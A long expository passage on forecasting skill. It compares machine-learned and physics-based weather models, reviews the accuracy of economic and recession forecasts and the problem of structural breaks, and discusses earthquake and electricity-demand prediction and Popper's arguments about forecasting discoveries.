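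Training a model without the equations is the direct way to test how much they contribute. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier kinds of attempt. Some groups built systems that start from raw observations but still train on reanalyses. Others trained on observations alone, but their systems remain well behind operational forecasts and mostly work on coarse grids of around 100 km.

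Zhao's group, mostly at Microsoft, built a regional system called ObsCast that uses no output from physics-based models at any stage. One network learns to turn scattered reports from weather stations, satellites and radar into a complete map by reconstructing hidden station readings from the surrounding data. A second network trains on those maps and forecasts up to 18 hours ahead on a grid of 0.05 degrees. It also uses data from balloons and polar-orbiting satellites over a wider area. The developers trained the system for the contiguous United States on data from 2018 to 2022 and tested it on the first three days of each month of 2023. They kept about 800 American stations out of the training to test whether it worked in places it had no data from.

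ObsCast had smaller errors than three operational physics-based models for temperature, humidity and wind near the ground at most ranges up to 18 hours, including at the stations left out. Beyond 14 hours, the best American regional model was slightly more accurate for temperature. For rain, ObsCast was more accurate for the first four to eight hours. The same design, retrained on European data, gave similar results against ECMWF's HRES, except that its temperature and dew-point forecasts were slightly worse in the last few hours.

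ObsCast already has much of its advantage when the forecast begins. At the stations left out, its map of present temperatures over Europe had errors about 30% smaller than those of the HRES starting state, and its lead shrinks as the forecast goes on. Part of the lead also comes from avoiding persistent errors in the physics-based models, such as overly strong winds near the ground, which a routine correction could reduce. These results suggest that ObsCast describes current surface conditions better than the physics-based models do, but they are weaker evidence that it better predicts how the weather develops. Its errors were also larger along the Canadian border, where weather enters from outside the region. No observation-only system has yet matched physics-based models for the whole atmosphere over the globe and several days ahead.

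### Combining the two

Learned models trained to minimise squared error produce forecasts that are too smooth. If a model places a sharp storm slightly wrong, the score penalises it once for the storm that did not occur and again for the one it missed, so a blurred storm scores better. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, therefore let AIFS guide the broad pattern and left the detail to the IFS. First they ran a ten-day forecast with a special version of AIFS. Then they ran the IFS with an extra term in its equations for temperature and for the rotation of the wind:

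extra rate of change = −(IFS value − AIFS value) ÷ 12 hours

Where the IFS is 1.2 K warmer than AIFS, this term cools it by 0.1 K an hour, on top of any change the equations produce. It acts only on patterns more than 2,000 km across and only in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where most weather occurs. The IFS advances in steps of 450 seconds, but AIFS gives a state only every six hours, so the team interpolated between the AIFS states.

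They ran over 600 ten-day forecasts between June 2024 and February 2026. Compared with the IFS alone, the hybrid gained 12 to 18 hours of lead time outside the tropics and up to a day and a half within them, and it used about 13% more computing. At a rate of one day per decade, the gain outside the tropics equals five to seven and a half years of progress. When Storm Amy reached Scotland in October 2025, the standard AIFS had underestimated the strongest winds in forecasts made nearly five days ahead, and the hybrid had come closest to the storm's actual structure. Canadian forecasters had earlier combined their physics-based model with GraphCast in the same way and gained up to 34 hours.

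The hybrid's gains show that AIFS predicts the large-scale flow better than the IFS does, even though the IFS solves the equations for that flow explicitly. The equations still add something AIFS lacks at scales below about 2,000 km, where the hybrid keeps the IFS's sharp fronts and more realistic cyclone strength. AIFS's weakness at these scales may come more from training on squared error than from learning from data, because learned ensembles, which train on scores for a range of outcomes, do not blur in the same way.

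### Forecasts for another climate

A model trained on the weather of 1979 to 2022 is useful later only if the atmosphere goes on behaving as it did then. Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate* with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an early version of AIFS, all trained mainly on ERA5 data from 1979 onwards. They started a ten-day forecast on every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The starting states for 1955 came from the extension of ERA5 to earlier decades, those for 2023 from ECMWF's analyses, and those for 2049 from a detailed IFS-based simulation of a world about 2.9 K warmer than before industrialisation.

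The models kept their skill in all three climates. Errors in temperature near the ground were about the same in 2049 as in 2023. They were larger in 1955, but still small enough for useful forecasts. Rackow and colleagues infer that the processes that drive day-to-day weather, such as the large waves in the upper winds, do not change substantially in a warmer climate.

However, the average temperature of the forecasts drifted. The table shows how much the model's own bias changed the global mean temperature over a ten-day forecast.

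| Year | Climate compared with 2023 | AIFS | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1.4 K colder | +0.3 K | +0.3 K | −0.3 K |
| 2023 | – | almost none | almost none | −0.3 K |
| 2049 | 1.5 K warmer | −0.4 K | almost none | −0.7 K |

AIFS warmed the cold year and cooled the warm one, moving both towards the climate of its training years. Pangu-Weather cools in any climate, and in 2049 it cooled by a further 0.4 K. GraphCast's good result for 2049 is partly luck, because its cooling of the land and warming of the tropical oceans cancelled out.

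These models receive no information about sea ice, and little or none about the ocean and the soil. In the simulation for 2049, the Weddell Sea off Antarctica has lost much of its ice and the air there is far warmer than today. All three models cooled that air strongly, as if the ice were still there. Their weights reflect both how air moves, which follows constant laws, and how warm each place usually was between 1979 and the end of their training, which has changed in the simulation.

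The 2049 test is limited because its "true" weather comes from a relative of the IFS, so the scores measure agreement with a physics-based model. The final training of AIFS and GraphCast also used ECMWF data, and Rackow and colleagues suspect that this explains why AIFS did even better in the first two days of its 2049 forecasts than in 2023. A change of 1.5 K is also much smaller than the difference between a warm week and a cold one in the same place, so much of the weather of 2049 would resemble weather in the training years.

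### Record heat, cold and wind

Weather that breaks local records is a harder test. The physical equations still hold when a record is broken, but a fitted model may fail outside the range of its data. In the two-station example, any wind above 28 m/s brings the town air from beyond the upwind station within the hour, so weights fitted to lighter winds would be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi forecast new local records of heat, cold and wind. All three underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin by which the old record was exceeded. HRES, a physics-based model, did better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models are structurally limited in extrapolating to unprecedented weather.

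Several later studies dispute the conclusion, mostly because the models in that comparison gave single values. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a city's temperature five days ahead is equally likely to be 34, 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and its record is 41 °C. The best forecast under squared error is 38 °C, with an average squared error of 8. Always forecasting 42 °C would give 24. If a scorer looks only at the days when the record was broken, though, the 42 °C forecast appears perfect and the 38 °C forecast is 4 degrees too low. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because scoring only extreme events rewards anyone who keeps predicting extremes.

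Biegert and colleagues applied several scores to the same forecasts of records in 2022 and showed how much the choice of score matters. The figures for heat cover lead times of one to ten days.

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each one observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
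| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

When only the cases where a record fell were counted, HRES generally scored best for heat, cold and wind, as Zhang and colleagues had found. Under a score that also counted false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at the longer ranges. But that score is biased too, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A city that would rather evacuate needlessly than be unprepared should prefer HRES's tendency to forecast too many heat records. The models provided roughly similar information about coming records and differed mainly in how often they forecast one.

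In a separate study from June 2026, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues corrected the forecasts before scoring them. They replaced each single value with a range of outcomes, assuming only that higher forecasts should go with higher outcomes. After this correction, forecasts that rise at the right times are useful even if they never rise far enough. GraphCast then beat HRES on records for every variable and range they tested in 2020. Because they fitted the correction to the same year that they scored, the result measures the most a forecaster could extract from each model.

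Learned ensembles avoid most of these difficulties because they give probabilities directly. Wessel and colleagues evaluated forecasts of heat records three days ahead using the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. WeatherNext 2 improved on the score of ECMWF's ensemble by 24%, and GenCast improved on it by 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records of 2022, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles. In London in July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 of ECMWF's members even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead. The statistical correction reduced the share of missed records about as much as the learned models did, but it improved the Brier score by only 14%.

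Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the record*) tested four learned ensembles on the same year, with ERA5 as the reference. Their score covers only the part of the forecast beyond the old record, and it counts false alarms as well as misses. All four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold. The gains two days ahead were 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold, but by day ten they had shrunk to 2 to 10% for heat and 9 to 17% for cold. The results for wind were weaker. Three ensembles were 16 to 19% better than ECMWF's two days ahead, but two of these lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer ranges. The fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was 29% worse than ECMWF's ensemble from the start.

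Some of these gains come from avoiding false alarms rather than from forecasting records well. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record fell and the model had rightly given one a low probability. On the records that did fall, a score of its whole forecast was 3% worse than ECMWF's. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is poor evidence that a model can extrapolate. The evidence is better for cold. On events far beyond the old cold records, all four learned ensembles had smaller errors than ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's error was about half as large. For heat, Van Velthoven and colleagues had only 28 comparable cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwave.

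The comparison also depends on the reference data, because ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses differ on which records were broken. Wessel and colleagues counted about 623,000 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 796,000 in the operational analyses, with only 317,000 in both. Against ERA5, the advantage of the learned ensembles mostly disappeared, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models had an advantage, but a smaller one than against the operational analyses. Three days ahead, the gain in Brier score was 10% for WeatherNext 2 and 7% for GenCast.

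The claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond the record has therefore not held up for temperature, at least for ensembles and within the margins seen so far. For wind, the question remains partly open, since HRES had smaller errors on the wind records that occurred, whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. They also note that a new record in one place may resemble conditions elsewhere in a global model's training data. Heat that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model can apply what it learned from Madrid because air follows the same laws in both cities.

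### Known laws and constant laws

Learned models, like the Meteorological Office's old index of weather maps, depend on the atmosphere continuing to behave as it has, without requiring that its laws be known. Richardson's objection to the index, that no map ever repeats, does not apply to them because they fit relations between a place and its surroundings, and similar situations recur all over the globe every day. They need an enormous number of examples in place of the equations, which is more than the index could provide.

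So known laws are not strictly necessary for short forecasts in regions with many instruments. The evidence is less clear for global forecasts of several days. Learned models beat the physics-based system at these forecasts, but they use training data and starting states that seventy years of physics-based forecasting made possible. Nobody has shown that forecasters could have reached the same skill from raw observations.

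Knowing the laws also helps explain bad forecasts, as it did with the European one of February 2014. But Rackow and colleagues could not say why GraphCast and AIFS, which are similar in design, behaved so differently under 2049 conditions, and could only propose new training runs with other inputs.

All the experiments still depended on constant laws. Each used weather from one time or place to forecast weather in another, and the air obeyed the same laws throughout, including in the simulated 2049. The models drifted back towards their training climate because conditions had changed in ways they had no input for, which is the closest the atmosphere comes to a change in the rules. Physics-based modellers know in advance that energy will still be conserved in 2049 and that the sea ice may be gone. A learned model fits permanent and temporary regularities in the same way, so its developers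 depend more on the past being a good guide, and they may discover which regularities were temporary only when the forecasts begin to drift.

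## What happens to forecasting where the regularities shift?

Economists, like the developers of learned weather models, fit formulas to past data, but the relations in economic data often change. Some kinds of change harm forecasts more than others, and a small invented model makes this easier to see.

### An illustration: a quantity that drifts

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate a quantity that nobody can observe exactly, such as the underlying growth rate of an economy. Each period, the forecaster gets one observation, which equals the quantity plus random noise with variance r. Variance is the average squared error, so a variance of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1. If the quantity is constant, the forecaster can average all n observations, and the variance of the estimate is r/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

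Now let the quantity take a random step every period, with variance q. Old observations then describe a value that the quantity has since left. The best method is to keep a running estimate and move it part of the way towards each new observation. The variance of that estimate falls at first, but it stops at

floor = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) ÷ 2

The table uses r = 1 and q = 0.01, so each random step is typically a tenth the size of the noise.

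| Observations | Variance if the quantity is constant | Variance if it drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

With drift, a thousand observations give an estimate about as accurate as ten or eleven observations of a constant quantity would. Once the estimate's variance reaches its floor, the best method moves the estimate 9.5% of the way towards each new observation, and an observation from twenty periods ago has about a seventh of the weight of the newest. Each period ahead adds q to the forecast's variance, which is about 0.195 at ten periods.

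Better instruments still help. If they halve the typical noise, r falls to 0.25 and the floor drops from 0.095 to 0.045. For a constant quantity, the same instruments would cut the variance to a quarter. Drift therefore reduces the benefit of better instruments, and lengthening the record beyond the first few dozen observations adds almost no benefit.

Change alone doesn't cause this. If the quantity rises by exactly 0.1 every period and the forecaster knows it, subtracting the rise brings the variance back to r/n. If the forecaster knows the rise is steady but must estimate its size, the variance is about 4r/n, which still shrinks towards zero as n grows. A drift with a known rule is itself a constant law. Temperature, for example, changes with the seasons all year, and this doesn't prevent forecasting. Even the random drift in the example has a constant q, which the forecaster can use to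 decide how fast to discard old data, but in a real economy q may not be constant.

### Four decades of economic forecasts

Economic forecasters have had regular data and public scores for long enough to show whether their skill has improved over time. Heilemann and Stekler (2012), in *Has the Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Germany Improved?*, scored year-ahead forecasts of German growth and inflation from 1967 to 2010. They compared forecasts from a group of research institutes, the government's Council of Economic Experts, the government itself and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The table gives the average result of the four, with errors in percentage points.

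| Period | Growth: average error | Growth: error relative to variability | Inflation: average error | Inflation: error relative to variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1980–89 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1990–99 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2000–10 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The relative columns divide the root-mean-square error by the standard deviation of the outcomes in the same decade. A value of 1 means the forecasts did about as well as predicting the decade's average every year, although nobody knew that average in advance. By this measure, growth forecasts were no better after 2000 than in the 1970s. Inflation forecasts look better in percentage points, but by the 2000s inflation varied so little that an error of half a point did not show skill. Heilemann and Stekler conclude that the temporary gains came mainly from calmer economies.

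They also tested how much better the forecasts could have been. They gave a German economic model the actual values of everything it does not predict, such as world trade, interest rates and the price of oil. For 1980 to 1989, its growth errors averaged 0.6 points, about 60% the size of the forecasters' errors, and it missed no turning points. Its inflation errors were about the same as theirs. Much of the error in growth forecasts thus came from wrong assumptions about these inputs, which a better model of the German economy would not have corrected. The test favors the model because it uses outcomes that no forecaster could have known.

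Evidence from other countries is similar, with exceptions. The OECD's year-ahead growth forecasts for the United States had average errors of 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.0 points over the same four periods. For the United Kingdom, the average error fell from 1.4 to 0.8. Victor Zarnowitz, an American economist who examined US forecasts, found no sign that they had become systematically worse and no definite trend towards improvement.

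Recessions cause many of the largest errors in economic forecasts. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, collected forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted as a recession every year in which output fell, and found 153. In April of the year before, the average private forecast predicted a fall in output in only 5 of them. It also predicted 8 recessions that did not happen.

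That makes 1,150 correct calls out of 1,306, counting the years when forecasters rightly expected growth. Always predicting "no recession" would have given 1,153, so at a lead of more than half a year the forecasts had no skill at distinguishing recession years from others. They also overestimated growth in recession years by nearly six points on average. By October of the recession year, forecasters recognised 118 of the 153 recessions, but most of the year had passed by then.

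The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) forecasts were almost identical, and missed 147 of the 153 at the same early date. A separate count by the economist Andrew Brigden, which BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported, goes back to 1988 and uses later forecasts. It found that the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns by the spring of the year in which they occurred. According to VoxEU, forecasters predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008–09 at the end of the previous year. In September 2009 they predicted that eight countries would be in recession in 2010, and three of them were.

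An and colleagues found one sign of progress. In April of the recession year, forecasters missed 45 of the 70 recessions before the Great Recession but only 24 of the 83 from then on. This is weak evidence of better methods, because many of the later recessions were probably part of a worldwide slump that was already obvious by that April.

Forecasters may miss recessions because they lack information, or because a lone wrong call would damage their reputation more than a correct one would help it. An and colleagues found that forecasters underestimate strong booms in much the same way, which they think somewhat favours the first explanation. The finding also fits a suspicion economists voiced after 2008 that their models always pull forecasts back towards a normal state.

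### Structural breaks

A structural break is a lasting change in the relations that forecasters fitted their method to. In the 1990s the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry rebuilt the theory of economic forecasting around such breaks. They assumed that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift abruptly, whereas the traditional theory assumed that the model described the economy well and that the economy's structure would stay the same.

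One of their results is that a wrong model does fairly little harm as long as nothing shifts. Suppose a growth model leaves out the oil price. Its errors will be larger than necessary, but they will average out to zero because the model's constant already includes the average effect of oil. They will also be about as large as in the past, so users know what to expect. Forecast failure, where a model does much worse than its own record suggests, usually requires a break. The most harmful kind is a location shift, a change in the average level around which a variable moves.

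In an invented example, unemployment has a usual level of 5%, and each year the gap between the actual rate and that level halves. A forecaster has discovered this rule exactly but does not notice when the usual level rises to 8%. The table compares three forecasts for the years that follow, each made one year ahead and leaving out random noise.

| Year after the break | Actual | Rule with the old level (5%) | "Same as last year" | "Half of last year's change again" |
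|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 5.75 | 6.50 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 7.63 | 6.13 | 7.25 | 7.63 |
| 4 | 7.81 | 6.31 | 7.63 | 7.81 |

All three forecasts miss the break. After that, the carefully fitted rule is 1.5 points too low every year, and it predicts a fall each time unemployment rises, because its forecasts always move back toward 5%. The forecast of no change ignores causes, but its error halves every year.

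The last column uses the forecaster's rule in a different form. Subtracting one year's equation from the next year's cancels the usual level and leaves a rule that each year's change is half of the previous one. This version has no old level to go back to, so it recovers after a single miss.

The adjusted version does worse in calm times. It treats last year's random noise as a real change, which makes its typical error about 40% larger than the original rule's. In this example, the adjusted version is better after the break if the typical size of the noise is less than 1.5 points, the amount by which the original rule keeps missing. Clements and Hendry describe such methods as a kind of insurance, because the forecaster accepts somewhat larger errors in calm times as protection against a long run of errors in one direction.

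Such runs occur in real records. CBO (2023), the budget office of the US Congress, reviewed its own forecasts since 1976 and listed the long decline in interest rates among its main sources of error. Its five-year forecasts for three-month Treasury bills were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average, and a consensus of about fifty private forecasts was too high by 1.3. Forecasters kept expecting higher rates as rates fell. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that the US central bank and professional forecasters predicted too little inflation throughout the 1970s and then too much for two decades.

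Breaks also change which variables predict well. In research on stock prices covered by Rossi's survey, the price of oil was an important predictor in the 1970s but later stopped being one. Most models that once predicted stock returns well now do worse than the historical average. The variables that would have helped forecasters before the 2007–09 recession differ from those that help in normal times. A causal model has an advantage only while its causes keep working in the same way. A forecast of no change doesn't rely on causes, so simple adaptive methods can forecast better after a break even when economists have identified the right causes.

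Rossi stresses that a change in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasts to get worse, and advises economists to test the forecasts rather than search for such changes. In the unemployment example, a change in the speed of adjustment would do little harm while unemployment stayed near its usual level, because the rule's forecasts would still be right on average.

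Combining forecasts also gives partial protection, since a break rarely affects every model in the same way. The recession tool that the OECD (2025) describes tests many combinations of variables for each country, keeps the equations that fit well and make economic sense, and averages their predictions. The OECD notes that simple averages often outperform more complex ways of combining forecasts. Averaging doesn't help when all the models are based on the same outdated level, as happened with the fifty interest rate forecasts.

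Economists find it harder than weather forecasters to turn a known fault in their forecasts into a lasting improvement. Earlier research had found that GDP forecasters respond inefficiently to changes in monetary policy. Croushore (2025) tested whether anyone could have used this finding to improve forecasts with the data available at the time, and found it difficult. A correction that works on past data may fail on new data, because the error it corrects can change.

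### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that economic relations should be expected to break because people base their decisions on the circumstances they expect, and government policy is part of those circumstances. He concluded, in a sentence that Rossi quotes, that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

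unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation averages 2%, and people expect 2%. In years when it happens to reach 4%, employers hire more and unemployment falls to 4%. In years with no inflation, unemployment is 6%. An economist who sees only inflation and unemployment will fit the line

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The line fits the data perfectly. A government that wants 3% unemployment reads off the line that it needs 6% inflation, so it raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there. Unemployment may fall at first. But people come to expect 6%, the difference in brackets goes to zero, and unemployment returns to 5%. The line is now 8 − 0.5 × inflation. Its slope is the same but its level has moved, so the policy has caused a location shift.

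Milton Friedman had made the same argument in 1968, when he predicted that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. The economist John Cochrane, in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, presents this as a success for simple economic logic over the large computer models of the time. The 1970s did bring high inflation together with high unemployment, but they are not a clean test because oil shocks also raised prices. Rossi attributes the decade's inflation forecast errors to oil prices that nobody could forecast.

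Lucas's argument led many economists to build models from things they hoped would stay the same when policy changed: tastes, technology and the way people form expectations. In the example, a model that includes expected inflation would still hold after the change. This approach has been disappointing as a way to improve forecasts. Cochrane writes that big structural models predict no better than simple correlations, because so many other unpredictable events intervene.

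Another reply limits the critique to questions about what a change in policy would do. On this view, a forecaster can use a relation that nobody understands, but a policymaker should not rely on it. Cochrane's example is the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which gives a good signal of coming recessions. A government would not prevent a recession by forcing the gap to change, but someone who only wants to know whether a recession is likely can keep using the signal, at least until policy changes enough to make it unreliable.

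Other economists doubt that the effect is large in practice. Christopher Sims argued that lasting changes in policy rules are rare, and that most policy decisions are ordinary variations that people already allow for. If so, a fitted relation can remain useful for years. Rossi describes a complication that arises even when the rules stay the same. If a central bank counteracts every predictable movement in inflation, only unpredictable movements remain, and a sound model will appear unable to forecast inflation.

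Some economists reverse the contrast between the two kinds of forecast. One who had run the UK Treasury's model argued on LSE's Brexit blog in 2017 that models are poor at predicting what will happen but good at estimating the effect of one change with all else equal. Forecasts that British growth would stall by the end of 2016, after the vote to leave the European Union, proved wrong because sterling's fall helped exporters, the Bank of England eased policy and the world economy grew faster than expected. He still considered estimates of the effects of new trade barriers reliable, because they rest on detailed studies of trade.

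He may be right, but estimates of this kind are much harder to score. Nobody can observe a Britain that voted to remain, so an estimate of the effect of leaving may never be cleanly tested. Skill in making such estimates could therefore improve or stagnate for decades without anyone being able to show which.

### Earthquakes: constant laws and no better short-term prediction

In economics, the regularities shift and forecasting skill has barely improved. That fits the claim that constant laws matter, but it can't show that they are enough. Earthquake prediction is a test of whether they are. Rock obeys the same physics as it did a million years ago, and forecasting an earthquake does not affect the fault. Yet despite decades of research, nobody can reliably predict the time, place and size of a large earthquake days or weeks ahead.

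The best-known attempt to predict an earthquake took place at Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had occurred there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or about every 22 years. In the 1980s seismologists predicted another around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come by 1993. They installed instruments across the area to record any warning signs. The earthquake came in September 2004, 38 years after the previous one, and the instruments recorded no clear signal beforehand.

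Seismologists lack an accurate starting state for their calculations. Faults break kilometres underground, and whether one breaks today depends on the stress and friction along its surface, which nobody can measure in enough detail. Richardson's 1922 weather forecast failed for a similar reason, but meteorologists could later measure the atmosphere with more balloons and satellites. Seismologists also understand friction in laboratory samples better than friction on a fault a hundred kilometres long.

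Even a good map of the stress might not be enough for forecasting. Many seismologists think that large and small earthquakes start in much the same way, and that the final size depends on whether the rupture jumps from one patch of the fault to the next. Small differences in stress could then determine whether an earthquake is a tremor or a disaster. Small errors also grow in the atmosphere, but they take days to do so, which leaves time for useful forecasts.

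Scoring earthquake forecasts is also slow. Parkfield has provided one test since 1966, and other faults provide one every few centuries. In February 1975, after a swarm of smaller shocks, Chinese officials evacuated much of Haicheng shortly before a magnitude 7 earthquake. In July 1976, an earthquake in Tangshan killed about 240,000 people without a comparable warning. A method that depends on foreshocks fails when there are none, and it can raise false alarms because most small shocks are not followed by larger ones.

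Seismologists have skill where they have many events to learn from. After a large earthquake, the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the shock, so the tenth day brings about a tenth as many as the first. The Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori published this rule in 1894, and agencies now use refined versions of it to issue the probability of further shocks. Seismologists found this constant regularity by counting aftershocks, without calculating the stress on any fault. Constant laws helped here because seismologists could observe the rule's inputs, the time and size of the first shock.

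### Electricity demand: useful forecasts from changing habits

Unlike the weather, electricity demand has no agreed governing equations. It depends on when millions of people cook, wash or turn up the heating, and their habits change. Grid operators still have to forecast it, because supply must match demand at every moment. For large grids, day-ahead forecasts are commonly off by about 1 to 3% on average.

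Forecasters predict electricity demand from the hour, the day of the week, holidays, recent demand and the expected temperature. In the early 1990s Puget Sound Power and Light, a utility in Washington State, compared rival methods over two years. A team that included the economists Robert Engle and Clive Granger entered a separate regression for each hour of the day, with an adjustment for the errors of previous hours. Their method did extremely well against a wide range of more complicated ones. Entrants revised their models for the second year, but many could not match the team's first-year results. Like the running estimate in the drift example, the adjustment for recent errors lets the forecast follow a change that nobody has explained.

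Part of the gain in electricity demand forecasting comes from better weather forecasts, so the field benefits from the equations for the atmosphere without needing equations for human behaviour. In a French winter, each degree of cold adds about 2.4 gigawatts to demand because many homes have electric heating, and the highest peaks are around 100 gigawatts. At those peaks, an error of one degree in tomorrow's temperature forecast causes an error of about 2.4% in the demand forecast, and halving the temperature error removes more than one percentage point. Better temperature forecasts improve demand forecasts as long as the estimated link between cold and heating is up to date.

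It is hard to say how steadily their skill has risen. Few operators publish decades of scores calculated the same way, as ECMWF does, and demand becomes harder to predict when homes add solar panels or electric cars. There is stronger evidence on how forecasters recover from a sudden change. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, demand fell by more than a tenth and the morning rise came later, so models fitted to earlier years overestimated demand. Researchers at the French utility EDF let the weights of an existing model drift, using the mathematics of the drift example, and cut the errors substantially without giving the model any information about the lockdown.

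This works because a forecast for tomorrow needs the relations to hold for only one more day, and the forecaster can see the next evening how far they have moved. The same industry's ten-year forecasts did badly. American electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until 1973, which doubles it in a decade. After the oil shock, growth fell to between 2 and 3%, but for years utilities kept forecasting something closer to the old rate, lowering their projections a little each time. They ordered power stations for demand that never came and later cancelled many of them. If a break of this size happens about once a decade, it will fall within most ten-year forecasts but almost no day-ahead ones.

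## Can a process be forecast if it depends on discoveries not yet made?

The oil shock that upset the utilities' ten-year forecasts changed the price of a familiar product. A discovery can go further and create products and industries that earlier data don't cover. The philosopher Karl Popper gave two separate arguments that this makes the long-run course of history unpredictable.

### Popper's two arguments

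Popper argued against historicism, his name for the doctrine that social scientists should predict the course of history. His main example was Marxism. Historicists asked why nobody should be able to predict revolutions when astronomers can predict eclipses so far ahead.

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, argued that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. An economist can say that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, prices are controlled and nobody punishes offenders. To predict an actual black market fifty years ahead, the economist must also know that those conditions will hold then. Popper concluded that long-range prediction works only for systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent", such as the solar system, which vast empty space protects from interference. He held that society is not such a system because discoveries keep producing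 new situations, though he allowed some foresight where history repeats itself, as in the way new tyrannies arise.

The atmosphere only partly fits this description. The sun and the sea constantly act on it, and no weather map recurs exactly. But weather forecasters need the conditions to hold for only a few days, and they measure the atmosphere again every few hours. Popper's argument is about long ranges, so successful weather forecasts don't refute it. The contrast between day-ahead and ten-year forecasts of electricity demand fits his argument well.

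Popper also argued, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the future course of history. His reasons were that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. He supported the second premise by claiming that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. For example, if a chemist could work out today what she will discover next year, she would have discovered it today.

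The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper as saying that his own argument rules out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence the outcome. The essay suggests this leaves room for cliodynamics, Peter Turchin's attempt to find mathematical regularities in history and test them.

### From the invention to its effects

Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument a simpler form in *After Virtue* (1981). Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the axle. Nobody can now fulfil the prediction, because the forecaster has just invented the wheel.

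The wheel example works because the prediction describes how the wheel is built. A forecaster could instead have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones, describing the invention's effect without inventing it. Similarly, a doctor in 1950 could describe what a polio vaccine would do without knowing how to make one. MacIntyre's argument applies to discoveries that need new concepts, and many don't. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict the atomic weight and density of an unknown metal. A French chemist found it four years later and called it gallium.

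So discoveries that can't be predicted may still have predictable effects. An invented example shows when this can happen. Engineers in one industry start 100 small research projects a year, each with a one in ten chance of success, and each success cuts the product's cost by 1%. Another industry has a single project, with a one in ten chance each year of a breakthrough that cuts the cost by 63%. In both industries, nobody can say which projects will succeed, and the average pace of progress is nearly the same.

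After ten years, the first industry will have had about 100 successes, give or take 10, and its cost will be between 33% and 40% of its starting level. The second has a 35% chance of no breakthrough, which would leave its cost unchanged, a 39% chance of one, which would cut its cost to 37% of the starting level, and a 26% chance of more, which would cut it to 14% or less. Forecasters can therefore predict the effect of unknown discoveries when there are many small ones and the rate of success is steady.

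Popper could reply that nothing guarantees a steady rate, because engineers might run out of ideas or a new theory might make every project easier. This is a fair reply, and the argument then depends on evidence of how steadily real technologies have improved.

### A defence of loose laws

Before anyone had tested that question statistically, Helmer and Rescher (1959) of the RAND Corporation defended prediction without strict laws. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, they argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure only in the exact sciences. An explanation has to show why one thing happened and the alternatives did not, while a prediction only has to make one outcome more credible than the others to be useful.

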